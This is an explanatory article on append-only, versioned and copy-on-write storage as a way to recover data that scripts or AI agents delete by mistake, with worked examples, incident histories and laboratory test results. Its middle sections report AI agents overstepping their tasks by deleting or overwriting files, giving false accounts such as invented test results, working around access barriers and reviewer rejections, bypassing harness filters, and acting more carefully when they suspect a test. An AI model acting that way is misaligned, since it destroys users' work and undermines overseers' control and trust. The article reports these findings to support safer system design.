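# Append-only and versioned storage as protection against deletion by automated systems

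## What are append-only and versioned stores?

An append-only store accepts new records but does not change or remove existing ones. A versioned store lets people and programs change and delete items, but it keeps the earlier states of each item. Databases, cloud storage services and accounting software use both designs, often for reasons that have little to do with accidents. They also protect against mistaken deletion. If a program deletes something its owner wanted, the old contents are still in the store and the owner can recover them. The program might be a nightly clean-up script or an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task by running commands or calling tools, often without a person approving each step.

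### One deleted record in three stores

Suppose a shop keeps a record for each customer. On Monday a clerk creates record 4117 for a customer whose phone number ends in 20. On Friday at 09:00 the clerk enters the customer's new number, which ends in 35. At 15:00 that day, a program that removes inactive accounts deletes the record by mistake. What remains of the record depends on the type of store.

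| Store | After the phone change | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites in place | The record with the number ending in 35 | Nothing |
| Append-only | Two entries: "created, number ends in 20" and "number now ends in 35" | The same two entries and a third, "4117 deleted" |
| Versioned | A current version (35) and an older one (20) | A delete marker as the current version, with both older versions behind it |

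A store that overwrites in place loses the old phone number when a new one is written, and the whole record when it is deleted. Fragments may remain on the disk until new data overwrites them, but nobody can rely on recovering them.

In the append-only store, the third entry is a delete marker (also called a tombstone), a new record that marks an item as gone while its old contents remain. Reading takes some extra work because no single entry is enough to establish an item's current state. O'Reilly's *Log-Structured Storage*, a textbook chapter on database design, describes how such software combines records from several files to find an item's final value or determine that the item no longer exists.

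Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs a versioned store called the Simple Storage Service, or S3. It holds files, which AWS calls objects, in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *How S3 Versioning works*, a write to an existing name adds a new version with its own ID and keeps the older version. A plain delete request adds a delete marker on top of the existing versions and removes none of them. A program that then requests the object by name gets a "not found" error, but it can still get the contents of an older version by requesting that version's ID. According to AWS's *Working with delete markers*, the marker has a name and a version ID but no data, and an ordinary listing of the bucket omits the object. The deletion therefore looks complete to the program that requested it, and the owner has to request a list of all versions to see that the older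 ones are still there.

A store that supports versioning or is called append-only may not keep old data. S3 buckets are unversioned by default, so the protection begins only when someone turns versioning on, and even then some changes, such as edits to an object's tags, create no new version. Many databases append new records because appending is fast, but later copy the current values into a new file and discard the rest. In such a database, record 4117 would survive only until the next clean-up. An owner who wants protection therefore has to check how long the store keeps old records, as well as how it writes new ones.

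### Ledgers, logs and write-once media

Append-only record keeping is older than computers. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) traced it to bookkeeping on clay tablets and paper, in which an accountant never alters the books and corrects an error by annotating it and making a new, compensating entry. Early computer systems followed the same rule. Each run read the old master file and the day's activity from punched cards or tape, then wrote a new master and left the old one unchanged. They worked this way partly because it was good accounting practice and partly because writing a new tape was easier than rewriting an old one. Discs and drums made it possible to update only the part of a file that had changed, and most disc-based systems began updating in place because it was faster.

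Gray compared two ways of keeping the past anyway. One stores an item's whole history together with the item. In the most complete proposal of the time, by the computer scientist Dave Reed, an item E is a list of values, each with the period in which it held:

E: ⟨V0, [T0, T1)⟩, ⟨V1, [T1, T2)⟩, ⟨V2, [T2, \*)⟩

The value V0 held from time T0 up to T1, V1 held from T1 up to T2, and V2 has held since T2. For record 4117, V0 would be the version with the number ending in 20, V1 the version with the number ending in 35, and V2 the delete marker. An address consists of a name and a time, so a request for "4117, Friday noon" returns the number ending in 35. A write closes the current period and opens a new one. If a transaction tries to write at or before the start of the current period, the system aborts it, because the write would change the recorded history.

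The other way to keep old versions is a log. The database keeps all current values together, where it can reach them quickly, and moves old versions to a separate history file, which it can use to undo an unfinished transaction or rebuild a past state. Logging suited the machines of 1981 better. In Reed's scheme, even reading an item updated its timestamp, so every read required a write. A conflict between two transactions also aborted the writer, whereas a locking system would have made it wait. An earlier proposal, by Davies and Bjork, also recorded which values depended on which others, so that correcting an error could also correct everything computed from it. Graham Wood at Newcastle showed that this dependency information grows exponentially. These objections concern particular schemes for coordinating transactions and mostly don't apply to a store that simply keeps old values. The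 remaining objection, the cost of space, has weakened as storage has become cheaper.

Write-once, read-many (WORM) media prevent anyone from modifying data after it is first written. Venti, a 2002 storage system from Bell Labs, does something similar in software. It computes each block's address from the block's contents, so new data with different contents will almost certainly get a different address and not overwrite an existing block. Venti also has no operation for removing blocks.

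### Soft deletion, purging and the retention window

Few owners want to keep every version forever, so most versioned stores also have a way to purge old versions, or remove them permanently. In S3, a delete request that specifies only the object adds a delete marker. A request that also specifies a version ID permanently removes that version, as AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* explains. Owners can automate both steps with lifecycle rules, which have similar names. "Expiration" adds a delete marker to the current version, while "NoncurrentVersionExpiration" purges the older ones.

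The retention window is how long a store keeps an old version before anyone or anything may purge it. Suppose the shop purges versions 30 days after newer ones replace them. The version of record 4117 that holds the current phone number became an old version on Friday at 15:00, when the delete marker replaced it, so the shop has 30 days from then to notice the deletion.

The purge permission is the right to purge, and a person, program or credential can hold it. In S3, the bucket's owner has it, as do users the owner has authorised. Owners can grant it by accident. AWS advises customers to restore a deleted object by removing its delete marker, which requires the permission to delete object versions, and this is the purge permission. A support tool that restores files this way can therefore also permanently delete them. A tool that reads the old version and writes it back as a new one does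 not need the purge permission. Some stores also offer locks that block purges for a fixed period.

Soft deletion is a simpler arrangement in which the system hides an item for a set period before removing its contents. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, describes soft deletion as the first layer of defence. The application immediately marks the data as deleted, and then only administrative code can reach it, such as a tool that support staff use to restore a customer's files. Common delays before destruction are 15, 30, 45 or 60 days. Beneath this is a layer Google calls "lazy deletion", in which the storage system keeps data for up to a few weeks after an application deletes it. If a developer's new code bypasses the application's trash folder, the data may still be recoverable from this second layer.

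Soft deletion alone protects less than versioning does. It keeps only an item's last state, so the shop could recover the number ending in 35 but not the one ending in 20. It also applies only to deletions. If the faulty program had blanked every field of record 4117 instead of deleting it, a store with soft deletion but no versions would have treated the change as an ordinary edit and lost the contents.

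### Replicas, backups, version histories and audit logs

Companies that lose data often had a copy of some kind. Whether the copy helps depends on what it contains and what a deletion does to it.

A replica is a second live copy that the system keeps in sync with the first. It protects against a failed disk or a fire at one site, and it puts data closer to users. It does not protect against a wrong deletion, because the system copies deletions to the replica like any other change. By 15:01 on Friday, record 4117 is gone from the shop's replica too. Google calls replication a "classic but flawed" answer to the question of whether a backup exists, because the errant delete will probably reach every copy before anyone can isolate the problem.

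A backup is a separate copy, made at intervals, that the owner can load back into the application. Much of what companies store can't be loaded back in this way. Google uses this criterion to distinguish backups from archives, which serve auditors and where taking a week to retrieve something may be acceptable. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to set a minimum frequency for backups, such as daily or weekly, and to keep the copies at another site. If the shop makes a backup every night at 02:00, Friday's copy contains record 4117 with the old phone number, and no backup contains the change made at 09:00.

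A snapshot preserves the state of a whole store at one moment, so a series of snapshots has the same gaps between copies. A record that a clerk creates and a program deletes between two snapshots appears in neither. Snapshots on the same system are quick to restore. Google suggests taking them several hours apart and keeping them for a few days, with cheaper copies kept for longer.

A version history has no such gaps, since it keeps a state for each change, but it has two other weaknesses. First, Google reports that revision history has helped its engineers with certain kinds of corruption but not with most accidental deletions, because some implementations treat deletion as a special case in which the earlier states must be removed too. A feature that lets users revert a document to an earlier version is therefore poor evidence that they could recover the document after a deletion. Second,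 the history usually sits in the same store as the current data, on the same software, so a fault or an attack low enough in the system destroys both. For that reason, a version history does not replace a backup. Google keeps copies on different kinds of components, since a bug in a disk driver, for example, is unlikely to affect tape.

An audit log records who did what and when. The shop's log might contain the line "15:00, clean-up program deleted customer 4117", which helps the shop identify what caused the deletion and list what is missing. The shop can't use the entry to restore the customer's phone number unless it also contains the old values. A database's recovery log normally contains old values because the database needs them to undo changes.

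### Recovery point and recovery time

Engineers measure a recovery by how much recent work is lost and how long restoring takes. NIST defines the recovery point objective (RPO) as the point in time before a disruption to which an organisation can recover its data, given the most recent backup. NIST's glossary entry *RPO* has "must be recovered" where the guide has "can", and people use the term both for the target and for what their backups allow. With nightly backups at 02:00 and a deletion at 15:00, the shop loses 13 hours of changes. If the deletion came just before the next backup, it would lose almost 24 hours of changes. The version history still holds the record's 09:00 state, so no changes to this one record are lost.

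The recovery time objective is the longest a system can be unavailable before the effects on other systems and on the organisation's work become unacceptable. NIST adds that it should normally be shorter than the total downtime the organisation can tolerate, since staff need time afterwards to process the work they missed. Even a full recovery can come too late. Google describes an email provider whose users lost access to their mail and used other accounts for about ten days. The provider then announced that the old mail was permanently lost, and several days later that it could recover all of it. For its own office applications, Google uses 24 hours as a starting point for how long is too long for users to be without their data.

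The two measures conflict with each other and with the goal of keeping independent copies. In Google's example, a database copies a transaction to a replica within seconds, exporting the database to the file system takes 40 minutes, and fully backing up the file system takes hours. The slower copies protect against more kinds of failure, but they are older when the owner needs them, and restoring one probably takes about as long as making it did.

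Both definitions fit an outage, which everyone notices at once. A mistaken deletion can go unnoticed for weeks while the rest of the store stays in use. If the shop discovers two weeks later that record 4117 is missing and resets its whole database to Friday morning, it recovers one customer's record but loses every order placed since then. To keep those orders, it has to retrieve only the missing record and merge it into the current data, which Google warns makes a restore significantly more complicated.

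## How do automated systems come to delete data they should keep?

The program that deleted record 4117 was following a rule someone had written. Suppose the rule deletes the records of customers who have placed no order for two years, and the shop once imported a batch of customer records without order dates. If the program treats a missing date as a very old one, it deletes every imported record within seconds on its next run. The programmer wrote a condition that also matched records they had not thought about.

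An agent, unlike a clean-up script, can delete the wrong records without anyone having written a rule about which ones to remove. Asked to "tidy up the customer list", it may decide that two entries are duplicates, then write and run a command that removes one of them. A colleague can read a script before its first run and try it on a copy of the data. An agent's command is harder to check in advance because the agent usually writes it moments before running it, and the same request may produce a different command tomorrow.

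### Google Music, 2012

Google examined 19 of its data recovery efforts and found that the most common losses visible to users came from software bugs that deleted data or broke references between pieces of data. The worst sudden losses happened when developers worked on deletion code in systems they did not know well, especially batch pipelines, which process very large amounts of data in one run. Google Music, a service that stored people's music collections, had such a pipeline.

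When a user deleted a track, Google's privacy policy required the company to remove the file and the information about it within a reasonable time. The service was growing quickly, so engineers rebuilt the deletion pipeline to make it more efficient. The new version first ran on 6 February 2012 and removed metadata, the records that tell the player where each audio file is. Nothing seemed wrong, so the engineers let a second stage remove the audio too.

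A month later, on 6 March, a user complained that the player was skipping tracks that had worked before. Staff investigated a possible streaming fault. The next day an engineer found that the metadata for one of these tracks had lost its reference to the audio, and he traced the loss to the deletion pipeline. The team disabled the pipeline and checked all the metadata. By 8 March they knew that the pipeline had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio references, which affected 21,000 users.

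The rule, to remove what users had deleted, was sound, but the timing was faulty. Such pipelines work in stages on short-lived copies of the data to avoid slowing down the live service. In an example Google gives, two stages run three hours apart, and the later one relies on the earlier one having finished. As the data grows, the earlier stage takes longer, and a few items are still unfinished when the later stage reaches them. Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process reaches the data first. It is hard to catch in testing because the pipeline handles almost every item correctly and may not repeat a mistake. At Google Music, changes made for speed had already made wrong deletions more likely, and the rebuild increased the risk further.

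Google had tape backups of the audio at other sites. The tapes contained 436,223 of the lost tracks, or about 73%. Recovering them required 5,475 restore jobs covering 1.5 petabytes of data. Trucks brought in thousands of tapes, which technicians loaded by hand. The storage vendor left 1,862 tapes out of the first delivery. Seventeen tapes were bad, but Google had written redundant data to other tapes in case of such failures. All 436,223 tracks were available again on 13 March. The recovery took just under seven days, including two that the team spent on an unrelated failure.

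The pipeline had deleted the other tracks, about 161,000, before the backup system copied them. Most were purchases or promotional tracks, which Google could replace from the store's originals because the bug had not affected those. Users had uploaded the rest, so Google's servers prompted the music software on their devices to upload the files again, which took more than a week. Google describes the recovery as complete but does not say how many of these uploads were restored. Neither the store's originals nor the files on users' devices had been kept for recovery.

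### What 290 public reports show about agents

The broadest evidence on agents comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which also presents YoloFS, a filesystem for undoing agents' changes. The researchers collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's database of software vulnerabilities (11). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

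The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated ways to attack) and 83 weaknesses (flaws with no demonstrated harm). They labelled 100 reports by hand to work out the categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

Among the 207 incidents and exploits, overwriting was the most common kind of harm, at 44%. Agents replaced source files with placeholder text or cut them to zero bytes. Soft deletion alone would not protect against this, since it doesn't apply to overwrites. Deletion made up 39% of the harm, and leaks of secrets such as passwords and keys made up 17%. In 42% of reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or secrets stored elsewhere on the machine.

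Owners can't rely on an agent to report its own mistakes. In the reports that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps.

Of the cases where the reports showed whether the owner could recover, 40% were unrecoverable, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%, such as work the user had not yet saved in version control. Recovery took substantial effort in 29%, for instance restoring from backups, and was easy in 31%. These shares cover every kind of harm, including leaks that no stored copy can undo, so they do not measure recovery from deletions alone.

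Zhong and colleagues traced causes to the model that generates the actions, the harness (the program that carries out the model's commands on the user's machine) and the user who approves the actions. A report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Where the cause lay | Reports (of 290) | Main causes, with number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), instructions planted by an attacker (21) |
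| Harness | 218 | Failed safeguards (147), policies too rigid for the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80), approval prompts that did not explain the effect (31) |

The 130 wrong actions include several kinds of mistake. In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, as when an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it went beyond the task, as when a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created and the agent deleted all the project's code. In 27 it misused a tool. One agent correctly chose to delete a file whose name was a single tilde, but its command deleted the user's entire home directory, because an unquoted tilde is shorthand for that directory on the command line.

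The study is evidence that these failures happen and of how they happen, but it doesn't show how often agents delete things they should keep. That would require knowing how many tasks agents carried out, and the study only collects complaints. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Copilot for 28, but the difference could reflect how many people use each product, what they use it for, or where they complain. Selection also distorts the shares within the sample. People who recover a file quickly have little reason to report it, so the 40% figure is probably too high for wrong deletions overall. The share of users who noticed the harm immediately, 83%, is likely too high as well, since people who never notice a missing file can't report it.

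### A law professor's files

An automated system can delete files during a task that requires no deletion. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. According to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*, he returned to a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and a set of class notes from 2023. Claude had found one wrong page reference, 485 instead of 484, and had not yet edited the notes.

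Baude recovered everything through Dropbox's version history. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reported that he had not asked the agent to organise or rearrange any files, and that the cause of the deletion and the version of Claude were unknown. The agent may have decided to delete files it took to be unnecessary, or it may have run a badly written command. Either way, the task involved no deletion, so an owner judging the risk from the request alone would have thought it very low.

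### What laboratories have measured

AI companies can run a known number of tests and count the failures, and some publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely. It ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when to stop and ask for the user's approval.

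| Rate of destructive actions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| With the confirmation policy (the default for users) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sol was OpenAI's earlier model. Both the newer model and the written policy removed every destructive action that the test could detect. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, which OpenAI's table does not give. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, so even 300 clean runs would be compatible with a true rate of 1%. In the same test, Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0% without the policy and 0.3% with it, a difference that is probably noise.

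OpenAI also tested the models on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. The models regenerated the last turn of each conversation, and another AI model simulated the results of their commands. An automated monitor then graded the behaviour by severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

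Astra's figure is about one flag per 1,600 tasks, or about six a day at a company whose agents carry out 10,000 such tasks a day. It is unknown how many of these would be deletions, because the category also includes leaking data and switching off monitoring. None of the four Astra cases that OpenAI describes involved deleting data. The simulation could also understate the rate, because a model that suspects a test may behave more carefully than it would at work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

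Training can reduce destructive behaviour, but later models can lose that progress. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. According to a copy of the results published by OwnYourAI, the model scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.76 for its predecessor and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. GPT-5.6 later did worse than its own predecessor on OpenAI's test of accidental data destruction, which Zvi, in *GPT-5.6*, called a scary place to see performance going backwards.

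Users of GPT-5.6 Sol soon reported losses of their own. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one case in which the agent emptied database tables by mistakenly running destructive tests. In another, the investor Matt Shumer lost nearly all the files on his Mac after giving the agent full access to the computer.

To test its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic selected coding sessions that contained destructive actions, had different models continue from a point in each session, and used another model to judge whether the new action was destructive. hugobowne's notes on the results, in *Claude Code*, give a rate of about 40% for the older Opus 4.6 and 15% for Mythos Preview in one place, and ranges of 40–48% and 18–25% in another. Either way, the newer model's rate was roughly half the older one's or less. The rates are high because Anthropic chose the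 sessions for their destructive actions, so they don't describe ordinary use. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, but that Mythos 5, an even later model, does sometimes take them.

All these figures will soon be out of date. By November 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

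### Why instructions, filters and approval prompts leave a remainder

The simplest safeguard is to tell the agent what not to do. OpenAI's confirmation policy works this way, and it helped Sol a good deal in OpenAI's test. But in 38 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model ignored an instruction it had received, and in 28 the instruction had disappeared. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so the harness condenses earlier parts of a long session and may drop a warning given at the start. Even a more obedient model can't follow an instruction it no longer has. An attacker can also plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

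Filters do not depend on the model's cooperation, because the harness compares each command with a list of patterns and blocks it, allows it or asks the user. Claude Code comes with about 150 rules, and VS Code Copilot has 122 in some 5,600 lines of code. These rules examine only the text of a command, and many different texts have the same effect. A filter that blocks "rm", the standard deletion command on Unix systems, does not block "unlink", "find" with its delete option, or a line of Python that removes the file. A permitted command can also do harm when it receives different arguments or runs a script whose contents the filter never checks. Zhong and colleagues found such filters at fault in 52 reports. In 77 reports, the agent got around a restriction on the harness's own file tools by using the command line, where the restriction did not apply.

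An agent that meets a barrier may look for another way to finish its task. OpenAI tested models in simulated office work where they met barriers such as "access denied" errors. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off its other safeguards. When a second AI model had reviewed a command, rejected it and told the agent not to try anything similar, Sol retried or worked around the decision in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

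Sandboxes limit which files a command can reach, however the command is written. This protects files outside the sandbox, but the agent can still delete any file it can change inside it, and those are usually the files the user is working on. A tight sandbox also blocks legitimate work, such as building or testing software, so many harnesses offer to rerun a failed command without the sandbox. Users who see that offer often enough may turn the sandbox off.

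An approval prompt leaves the decision to a person, who usually sees the command but not its effects. Approving "python3 setup.py" means approving everything in that script, and few people read it first. A session can also produce hundreds of prompts. Some users respond by switching on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", which contributed to 80 of the 290 reports. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection to let the agent remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Each unnecessary prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next one without reading it, so more prompts do not necessarily mean more protection.

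### The case for prevention

Preventing a wrong deletion avoids the need to restore the data. Google's engineers spent five days and used thousands of tapes to restore tracks that a correct pipeline would not have deleted, and they had no backup for some of the tracks. Prevention also protects data whose loss nobody would notice in time to restore it, and it is the only protection against a leak, since restoring an old version can't make a secret private again. The laboratories' results suggest that better training and clear instructions can prevent a large share of wrong deletions with little inconvenience to the user.

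Google responded to the Music incident mainly by redesigning the pipeline to remove that kind of race condition and improving its monitoring to catch runaway deletions before users did. Engineers are often reluctant to set alarms on deletions because the number that each user makes varies so much. Google recommends watching the total across all users and raising an alarm only at an extreme level, such as ten times the 95th percentile of past rates. That suits a faulty program that deletes hundreds of thousands of items, but it would not have detected the loss of one professor's syllabus.

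The most dependable way to prevent deletion is to withhold access, because an agent that can't reach a file can't delete it, whatever it decides or misunderstands. Baude's agent, for example, didn't need to be able to delete his syllabus. But owners can't always tell in advance which files a task will need, and an agent that is supposed to edit a file needs permission to overwrite it, which is enough to destroy the contents.

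For work that requires such access, better models and better rules reduce wrong deletions but do not eliminate them. If the shop's agents made 10,000 deletions a month and one in 1,000 was wrong, it would lose ten records a month. A model with a tenth of that error rate would reduce the loss to one. The shop could recover that record only if its contents still existed somewhere the agent could not erase them.

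## How does such a store make a deletion reversible?

To restore record 4117, the shop needs to know what the record contained just before the clean-up program ran. An append-only store can supply this because it keeps every change in order. Software works out the store's current contents from those changes, and can work out its contents at any earlier moment the same way. In *Turning the database inside-out*, a talk to programmers, Kleppmann (2015) described such a database as a constantly growing collection of facts that never change, which users can query as it stood at some point in time.

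### State as a function of the log

Number the records in the log r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and let Sₜ be the store's contents, or state, after record t. The store starts empty, as S₀, and each record turns one state into the next:

Sₜ = apply(Sₜ₋₁, rₜ)

The state at time t, Sₜ, is the result of applying records 1 to t in order. If record t deletes an item, the item is missing from Sₜ but still present in Sₜ₋₁, which depends only on records 1 to t − 1. To restore the item, the store appends a record that copies its contents from an earlier state into the newest one, leaving the existing history unchanged.

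The calculation only works if the same records always produce the same state. A record therefore has to give the outcome of a change, such as "4117 deleted", rather than the instruction that caused it. If the log contained the clean-up program's rule, "delete customers with no order for two years", replaying it next year could delete different customers.

### Seven records worked by hand

Suppose the clerk created three other customers on Monday along with 4117. The right-hand columns of this table show the last two digits of each customer's phone number after each change, with a dash where the customer is missing.

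| Record | Time | Change | 4117 | 4118 | 4119 | 4120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | Clerk creates four customers | 20 | 61 | 74 | 88 |
| 2 | Friday 09:00 | Clerk changes 4117's number | 35 | 61 | 74 | 88 |
| 3 | Friday 11:00 | Clerk deletes 4118, who has closed the account | 35 | – | 74 | 88 |
| 4 | Friday 15:00 | Clean-up program wrongly deletes 4117 and 4119 | – | – | – | 88 |
| 5 | Friday 15:30 | Clerk changes 4120's number | – | – | – | 52 |
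| 6 | Friday 16:00 | Owner restores 4117 from S₃ | 35 | – | – | 52 |
| 7 | Friday 16:05 | Owner restores 4119 from S₃ | 35 | – | 74 | 52 |

At 16:00 the owner notices that 4117 is missing and finds record 4, which removed it. The owner computes S₃, the state just before that record, reads the number ending in 35 and writes it back as record 6. Record 4 also lists 4119, which nobody had noticed was missing, so the owner restores that customer too.

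Copying only the wrongly deleted items out of S₃ avoids two mistakes. Resetting the whole store to S₃ would have changed 4120's number back to 88, and restoring everything deleted on Friday would have brought back 4118, whose account the clerk was right to close.

The owner could also have replayed the log without record 4. Applying records 1, 2, 3 and 5 gives 35, a dash, 74 and 52, the same as S₇. The two methods agree here because no later change depended on the deletion. If a clerk had noticed the gap at 15:40 and created 4117 again with a number ending in 93, the replay would have reached a record creating a customer who already existed. With either method, the log can show the conflict, but someone would have to find out which number was right.

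Adding a restore to the log and leaving record 4 in place has practical advantages. If 4119 turns out to have wanted to leave, the owner can reverse the restore with another deletion. The log also shows that 4117 was missing for an hour, which would explain why the customer is absent from a report printed at 15:45.

### Snapshots and discarded records

Replaying a long log from the beginning is slow, so most systems periodically save a snapshot of the state and apply only the records that came after it. With a snapshot of S₃, the shop can compute S₇ from four records instead of seven. Neon, a company that runs the PostgreSQL database on storage it designed itself, is a current example. PostgreSQL writes its changes to a log and stores its tables in fixed-size blocks called pages. Neon says its storage servers build the version of a page that a query needs by combining a saved copy with later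 log records. They then save these versions in object storage, which Neon treats as an append-only record.

An event log can recover the state after any record, unless someone has discarded the records it needs. Snapshots make it tempting to discard old records because the current state no longer depends on them. Suppose the shop takes a snapshot after record 5 and discards records 1 to 5. The snapshot contains only customer 4120. Record 4 gave only the names of the customers it deleted, and their phone numbers were in records 1 and 2, so nobody can restore those customers. If the shop had taken the snapshot after record 3 and discarded only records 1 to 3, it could still restore 4117 and 4119, but not 4118 or the earlier number for 4117.

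### Copy-on-write

Most programs that edit files pass the new contents to the file system without logging the change, and the file system often writes them over the old ones. A copy-on-write file system writes them to free space instead and leaves the old blocks alone. To take a snapshot, it only has to keep the list of blocks that made up the files at that moment. Quinlan and Dorward (2002) point out in *Venti* that such a snapshot is as complete as a full backup but takes up little more space than an incremental one, because it shares every unchanged block with the live files.

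A file that a program deletes after a snapshot can still be read from the snapshot. Once the owner or an automatic rule removes the last snapshot that includes the file's contents, the file system can reuse their blocks. Two of the file systems that Quinlan and Dorward describe, WAFL and AFS, kept only a few recent snapshots. Copying on write protects data only if the owner can reach the old copies. Flash drives, for example, write each new version of a block to a different place to spread the wear, but they reclaim the old one when they need the space and normally give the owner no way to read it.

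A snapshot records all changes since the previous one as a single change. To undo one command by an agent, an owner needs the changes grouped by command. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to group them. The paper proposes a shell, a program that runs a user's commands, in which the user describes a task in ordinary language and a language model writes the code. Both methods give each command its own layer of storage, which holds the new versions of files in one method and the old versions in the other.

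| | Overlay | Inverse overlay |
|---|---|---|
| New versions | In the layer | In the ordinary file system |
| Old versions | In the ordinary file system | In the layer |
| Other programs see the change | After the user commits it | At once |
| Undoing the command | Discards the layer | Copies the old versions back |
| Committing the command | Copies the layer over the old versions | Discards the layer |

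With an overlay, the user has to commit a command before other programs can use its results, often before anyone has noticed a mistake. Once committed, the command cannot be undone. Overlays also pile up, so after many uncommitted commands the system may have to search through every layer to find a file. Gyawali and colleagues therefore chose the inverse overlay, in which a long history does not slow down reading.

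Suppose an agent deletes a syllabus on Monday while tidying a folder, and the user doesn't notice until Friday, after editing other files there. With an inverse overlay, the syllabus is in the layer for Monday's command. The user can copy it back and keep the rest of the agent's tidying and all the later edits.

Undoing a command can also conflict with later commands. If a later command changed the same file, NaSh could detect this by comparing version numbers and prompt the user to choose what to do. Other conflicts are harder to find. When one command installs a software package and a later command installs another that depends on it, undoing only the first leaves the package manager in an inconsistent state, even though no file has an unexpected version number. Gyawali and colleagues think detecting such cases would require extensive tracing of what each program reads.

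The inverse overlay keeps each file as it was before a command changed it, so a file that a script creates and deletes within one command is lost. It also covers only commands that run through the shell. Committing a layer deletes the old contents, which Gyawali and colleagues compare to emptying a recycle bin. They suggest that the system could commit the oldest layers automatically when disk space runs low. An agent that rewrites many large files would then leave the user less time to undo earlier mistakes.

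### Addressing blocks by their contents

Venti, the Bell Labs archive, uses a hash of each block's contents as the block's address. A hash is a fixed-length number computed from data, and Quinlan and Dorward call this one the block's fingerprint. In most storage systems, a block's address doesn't depend on its contents, so a program can put new data at an old address.

Two different blocks could in principle have the same fingerprint. For n blocks and fingerprints of b bits, the probability p of at least one such collision is no more than the number of pairs of blocks multiplied by the chance that any one pair collides:

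p ≤ n(n − 1)/2 × 1/2ᵇ

Venti uses the 160-bit hash function SHA-1. Quinlan and Dorward calculated that in an exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes) of data, stored as about 10¹⁴ blocks of 8 kilobytes, the probability of a collision is below 10⁻²⁰. That calculation covers only accidental collisions. Nobody had found a SHA-1 collision in 2002, but researchers produced one deliberately in 2017, so a new system would need a stronger function. If a new block collided with a stored one, Venti would treat the new block as a duplicate and not store it.

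Most files need more than one block. An application that uses Venti collects the fingerprints of a file's blocks in further blocks, called pointer blocks, and repeats this until a single fingerprint remains, the root. For a file with blocks A, B, C and D, one pointer block holds the fingerprints of A and B, another holds those of C and D, and a root block holds the fingerprints of the two pointer blocks. When a user edits C, the application writes the new C, a new pointer block for C and D, and a new root block, and reuses the other four blocks. Both versions of the file can still be read in full, each from its own root fingerprint.

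The saving is much greater for large files. An 8-kilobyte pointer block can hold 409 fingerprints of 20 bytes each, so two levels of pointer blocks can cover a file of about 1.4 gigabytes. Changing one block of that file requires writing only three new blocks, or 24 kilobytes.

An application deletes a file by writing a new directory block that omits it, then new versions of the blocks above that directory, up to a new root. To restore the file, the application writes another directory block that includes the file's fingerprint. It doesn't have to copy the contents, because Venti still stores them.

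Venti keeps everything applications send it, so the application determines which earlier versions an owner can restore. The Plan 9 file system, which Quinlan and Dorward used, took a snapshot each day and kept changes made between snapshots on an ordinary disk, so intermediate versions could be lost. Quinlan and Dorward thought it unlikely that a system would send Venti every file operation, since Venti never frees space. They suggested a hybrid that would keep every version for a while and some versions permanently.

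No request to Venti can delete a block, but a program can delete the address that leads to it. Vac, an archiving tool for Venti, stores a directory of files and gives the user a 45-byte file containing the root fingerprint. If a clean-up script removes that file, every block survives but the user can no longer retrieve them. Venti's log records each block's type, when it was written and by which user, so an administrator can search it for a lost root.

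Venti also needs an index to find where each fingerprint's block is on disk. If a fault destroys the index, a tool can rebuild it from the log. The log itself has no such fallback. Quinlan and Dorward protected it against the failure of a single disk, but warned that fire, theft or a software bug could still destroy it, so they copied completed sections of the log to removable media.

### Delete markers in object stores

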